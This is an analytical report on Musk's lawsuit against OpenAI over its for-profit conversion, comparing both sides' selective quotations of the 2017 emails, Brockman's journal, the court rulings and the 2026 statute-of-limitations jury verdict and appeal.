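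Her descriptions of the two 2017 exchanges are more favourable to Musk than the full record. She wrote that on 20 September he was annoyed by "ostensible moves towards a profit motive", but he was answering an email in which Sutskever and Brockman objected to his control of the proposed company. She described Zilis's August email as setting out a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed, but Zilis also passed on questions about how much control Musk would have.

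The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had solicited donations subject to these commitments. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but found that they did not by themselves show that Musk was likely to win. She cited contrary evidence, such as material "implying that Musk himself considered the possibility" of turning OpenAI into a for-profit, and concluded that his chance of success was "a toss-up".

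She cited an exhibit to Musk's own amended complaint for that counter-evidence. She did not cite the December post in the order, so there is no sign that publishing the new texts and the company registration affected the outcome. She also treated Musk's interest in a for-profit as evidence to weigh against his emails, not as a refutation of them.

A toss-up might have been enough under the more lenient "serious questions" test. Gonzalez Rogers described this test but decided that the other factors were "derivative of, and dependent on" the likelihood of success, so uncertainty about whether there was a trust made them uncertain too. If there was a trust, the balance would "certainly tip" towards Musk, because Altman and Brockman had promised at the start not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, but without one there was nothing to protect.

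She was more receptive to the claim of irreparable harm than she had been at the hearing, because the argument had changed. The harm she accepted was to the public, whose tax subsidies might pay for a charity's conversion into a business. She said in a footnote that Musk's bid "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm", but she did not need to rely on that point.

Meyer wrote that if there was no trust, Musk would have no standing to challenge the conversion. But Gonzalez Rogers accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Musk had standing as a settlor (the person who creates a trust by giving property). She refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing, though Musk did not yet have proof.

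The judge offered a trial in autumn 2025 on the conversion and possibly the related contract claims, if the rest of the case waited. Michael Dorff of UCLA called the ruling "a big win" for Musk, because a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to go ahead with the conversion. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the ruling to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that the court needed more evidence, as quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Grundfest's summary is closer to the ruling, which denied Musk the order he asked for but let him keep pursuing his strongest claim.

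### OpenAI's March statement and April counterclaims

OpenAI (2025) welcomed the ruling in a statement on 14 March. It quoted the finding that Musk had not "demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", but left out the word "toss-up" and the offer of an early trial. It also said the court had dismissed several of his claims. The judge had dismissed two of the 26 claims outright, and removed Musk but not xAI from a third.

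In December, OpenAI had cited Musk's interest in a for-profit mainly to show that he was inconsistent. In this statement, it said that "in a way, Elon was right" in 2017 that OpenAI's structure had to evolve, presenting him as an early supporter of its own plan. It denied that any "conversion" of the nonprofit was coming, saying the charity would continue and hold a significant stake in the new public benefit corporation. It also repeated the December post's overstatement that Musk wanted to "merge" OpenAI into Tesla.

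On 9 April OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI, asking the court to stop what it called a campaign of harassment that included a "sham bid". OpenAI now used the 2017 story to explain his motive, saying that he had failed to get control, left, and later set out to damage the company that succeeded without him. In places, OpenAI's lawyers were more careful than the post. They said that Musk demanded sole control "at least in the short term", acknowledging his statement that this control would change. They also said plainly that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed with him that it was time to create a for-profit. Their agreement makes it harder to present the dispute as one between defenders and opponents of the nonprofit.

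Elsewhere they claimed more than the documents support. They wrote that Musk "observed" that the nonprofit "may not be the right one now", without mentioning that the words come from Brockman's second-hand report. They quoted Musk's remark about China as a reason to "change course" but left out his "maybe". After quoting his message of 20 September in full, they moved on to Tesla and omitted Altman's reply about the nonprofit, on which Musk's claim to the later donations depends.

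## What the journal, the testimony and the verdict added

Besides Altman's line about the nonprofit, Musk received another assurance in September 2017. Zilis emailed him that month that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In the ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the assurance as an email from Brockman to Zilis. She also wrote that Altman had told Zilis he was "[g]reat with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it".

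OpenAI did not include Zilis's email in the December post. The email helps Musk, because without it his case for a commitment in 2017 depends almost entirely on one sentence from Altman. But "would like to continue" expresses a preference, not a promise, and Musk received it second-hand through Zilis. OpenAI's evidence for his equity demand also came second-hand through her.

### Brockman's journal

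In discovery, Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes, which they call a diary and OpenAI calls a journal. The passages that became public in January 2026 are the most important addition to the record since the December post.

During the September 2017 negotiations, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". His worry about choice supports OpenAI's account that the founders objected to Musk's control, but his worry about money is missing from that account. In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they would give up equity to work with him. Brockman may have meant that and still wanted the money, but the founders were clearly thinking about more than an AGI dictatorship.

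The entry for 6 November, nearly seven weeks after the talks collapsed, is worse for OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected a nasty fight if they converted OpenAI, and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

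After a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit.

### The summary judgment ruling

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment on Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (a claim that depends on a special duty to the victim) and unjust enrichment. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had completed the restructuring Musk had tried to block. The nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft received a 27 percent stake in it.

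Gonzalez Rogers refused the request on all four claims on 15 January 2026. She relied on the journal mainly for the fraud claim. In California, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the 2017 assurances were not statements of fact and came after Musk had made most of his donations. She answered that the assurances concerned "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure", and that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive.

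On a motion like this, a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, and decides only whether there is a dispute that needs a trial. The judge therefore did not find that he lied. Toberoff told Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", which goes further than she did.

The dates are also a problem, because what matters is what a person intends when making a promise. Brockman wrote his most damaging lines in November, and he could have been sincere in September and then changed his mind. His September entries show that he wanted to get away from Musk, but not that he had already decided on a for-profit. His later message that OpenAI would "try our best to remain a non-profit" may be a better candidate for a misleading assurance, since he sent it after writing the journal entry, although a promise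 to try is easier to keep.

OpenAI argued that Musk had not created a charitable trust because he had given to a charity for its general purposes. Musk testified at his deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, that he had given on the terms that OpenAI must be open source and must remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a trial should decide whether he had attached those terms. She also rejected the argument that he could not sue because he had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a donor's money and pass it to charities the donor recommends.

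Her account of the donations is less helpful to Musk. She put the total at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. Because her total runs that late, an earlier cut-off date cannot explain why it is lower than the $44 million in his complaint. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled" and stopped the quarterly payments. After he left the board, he gave just under $10 million, all for rent.

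Musk had told the founders he would stop funding OpenAI until he had a firm commitment, and the quarterly payments apparently never resumed, which makes it harder to argue that he thought he had received one. He answered that he had agreed to continue once he "understood what the forward structure was", and the judge accepted that the continuing payments left a real dispute about whether he had relied on the assurances.

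The ruling is a poor guide to what Musk wanted in 2017. In the background section, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the other three founders appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. She did not mention the majority stake he had sought or the company he had registered. She also repeated his lawyers' claim that he insisted OpenAI "remain" a philanthropic endeavour, but the full notes of the call do not support that claim.

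### Musk's excerpts and OpenAI's longer ones

OpenAI published the January 2026 post the day after the ruling. The post includes passages that Musk's lawyers had quoted in a court filing, followed by longer extracts from the same notes, along with OpenAI's commentary.

| Notes | What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer extract adds |
|---|---|---|
| Call with Musk, September 2017 | OpenAI should remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a philanthropic "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
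| Founders' discussion, 6 November | "we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Sutskever had said he could "be made happy in the non-profit world" |
| What to tell Musk, 6 November | A commitment could turn out to be "a lie" | Brockman planned to say they had "concerns" and wanted to "see the fundraising landscape" |
| After the November meeting with Musk | Converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt" | Musk had been "super supportive of us trying" to raise money |

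OpenAI's complaint about the first passage is justified. Musk was describing a move away from the nonprofit form, and his lawyers presented his words as a wish to keep it. In the same call he said he would work out "the whole B-corp thing" the next day and wanted it to happen as quickly as possible. Together with the company registration that followed, this is the best evidence that Musk actively wanted a for-profit, stronger than any of the July and August messages in the December post.

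The notes also help Musk in places. He said the result must be "essentially philanthropic", that they must not lose the moral high ground, and that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". He also said he had never heard of a B-corp "until sam brought it up", so the idea for the legal form Musk later registered apparently came from Altman. Altman does not speak in the notes, and the conversation between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever sounds much more like three people planning together than a takeover by one of them.

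OpenAI claims in its commentary that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". The notes support much less than that. Nobody on the call said the nonprofit would control the company or own part of it. Sutskever raised the possibility of a nonprofit alongside a C corp but found it less appealing than a new company "beholden to the mission", and Musk agreed with him. The phrase "in some form" could mean a controlling foundation or a small charity with very little to do.

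OpenAI also credits Sutskever, "not Elon", with suggesting that the for-profit should have a connection to the mission. Sutskever put it more precisely, but Musk had asked for something philanthropic before Sutskever spoke.

The more colourful claims in OpenAI's commentary do not appear in the printed extract from the call notes. OpenAI repeats its claim about the $80 billion for Mars. It adds that Musk said he needed full control because he had been "burned" without it before, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. These claims may come from other conversations, but readers have only OpenAI's word for them.

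The extra context changes the meaning of "then it was a lie" in Brockman's journal. Brockman was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break. In the next lines he worked out a more honest thing to say, though Musk's lawyers described him as fretting about how to conceal the plan. The "morally bankrupt" line likewise reads as a reason not to convert OpenAI without Musk. It still hurts OpenAI, because sixteen months later the company announced a for-profit arm without him. By then Musk had left the board, and Altman had sent him a draft of the terms and an advance copy of the announcement.

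OpenAI's defence is that "committed" had a special meaning. It says that in early October Zilis relayed Musk's terms for continuing with the nonprofit: two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to leave for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. OpenAI says they never accepted, so nobody deceived him. This is plausible, since the "Honest Thoughts" email also mentions a non-solicit agreement and Musk did not go back to his quarterly payments. But OpenAI printed nothing that sets out the October terms or supports its claim that Zilis told them Musk might still accept a B-corp after six to nine months. If Musk did say that, it would badly damage his argument that he had insisted on a permanent nonprofit.

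OpenAI goes too far when it says that the founders' preference for a B-corp "was not a secret". It published no message in which they told Musk about it that autumn. According to Brockman's notes in the ruling, he and Sutskever told Musk in November that they wanted "to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". This statement was probably true, but it left out that they would have preferred a company. OpenAI says a company was first on their list of options, ahead of a well-funded nonprofit.

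OpenAI also left material out of its extracts. It cut a passage just before the notes of the meeting with Musk, and it did not print or explain the lines about "$1B" and "making the billions", which the judge had quoted the day before.

### What the witnesses said

The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity", as quoted in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), a critical account of Musk's testimony. OpenAI's lawyers used the December post's claims about equity and control to argue that Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit if he ran it.

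Musk admitted on the stand that he at first sought a majority stake, so OpenAI no longer needed Zilis's text about what he "sounded" like to show this. Musk and Altman still disagreed about how long Musk had meant to keep control. The board email supports Musk's account of what he expected, but it also supports Altman's point that there was no guarantee.

Musk also testified that he had given OpenAI "$38 million of essentially free funding", which it used to create an $800 billion company. He had used almost the same words on 20 September 2017, when he told the founders he would be a fool to go on "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". The similarity suggests that his grievance was real and predated ChatGPT's success. It also suggests that he saw the danger of funding a startup for free nearly seven years before he sued, which was a serious problem for his case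 under the statute of limitations.

Birchall, who managed Musk's money, followed Musk on the stand and was asked whether the donations carried restrictions. The paperwork for the intermediaries described Musk's contributions to them as "unconditional and irrevocable". Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that this wording did not stop him from suing, but the paperwork gave him no written evidence of a condition.

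### The verdict

Nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict covered two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It did not cover the fraud claims that had survived in January, for which Brockman's private intentions mattered most. The judge had put the antitrust claims and OpenAI's countersuit into a separate second phase.

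Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach also failed. Law360 reported that the jury did not need to decide it, while the Daily Journal reported that Microsoft also won because Musk had missed the deadline to sue.

The deadline depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, what he was suing over. He filed the federal suit in August 2024. The trust claim had a three-year limit, so he had to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the wrong before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, according to the January ruling, so the date for that claim was August 2022.

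Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The Daily Journal reported that the deal removed the cap on profits, but according to the judge, Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion at first, and the limit would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Musk also had a fair complaint about what Altman told him in 2019. Altman wrote that investors "should never expect a profit", but the company's profit cap was above $250 billion, and there is no evidence that Altman gave Musk the figure or told him that nearly all the charity's intellectual property had moved to the company.

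OpenAI pointed out that the direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for it in August 2018. In September 2020, eleven months before the earlier of the two cut-off dates, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That post is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had no reason to investigate until 2023.

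Musk's March 2019 request about the "for-profit arm", one of the least dramatic items in the December post, proved the most relevant to the question that decided the case. His October 2022 "bait and switch" message helped him more, because it came after both cut-off dates and fits his claim that he learned the truth late.

The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted its finding the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", Gold and Delouya reported for CNN.

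The claims would have been late whether Altman and Brockman had deceived Musk or dealt with him honestly, so none of this settles who was right about 2017. Murray and Andhov (2026) make the same point in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* about the larger questions of whether OpenAI strayed from its mission and whether its leaders enriched themselves.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) suggested that the argument that Musk wanted a for-profit under his control "apparently caught on with the jury". But it also reported that the jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form, so there is no way to know what they thought of that argument.

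### Musk's reply and the appeal

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that they had not decided the merits. He then wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when, but no court has found that they did. The deadline is also more than a technicality, because so much in this case depends on what a few people meant by short messages they wrote years ago.

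Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts normally accept a trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and when Musk should have known about the alleged breach is largely a question of fact.

It is unclear whether the judge has since entered a final judgment or how far the appeal had progressed by December 2026. OpenAI says on an undated page published after the trial that the jury ruled against Musk after "carefully weighing all the evidence" and that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. "Affirmed" usually describes an appeals court's decision, but OpenAI does not name the court and may mean only that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding in May.
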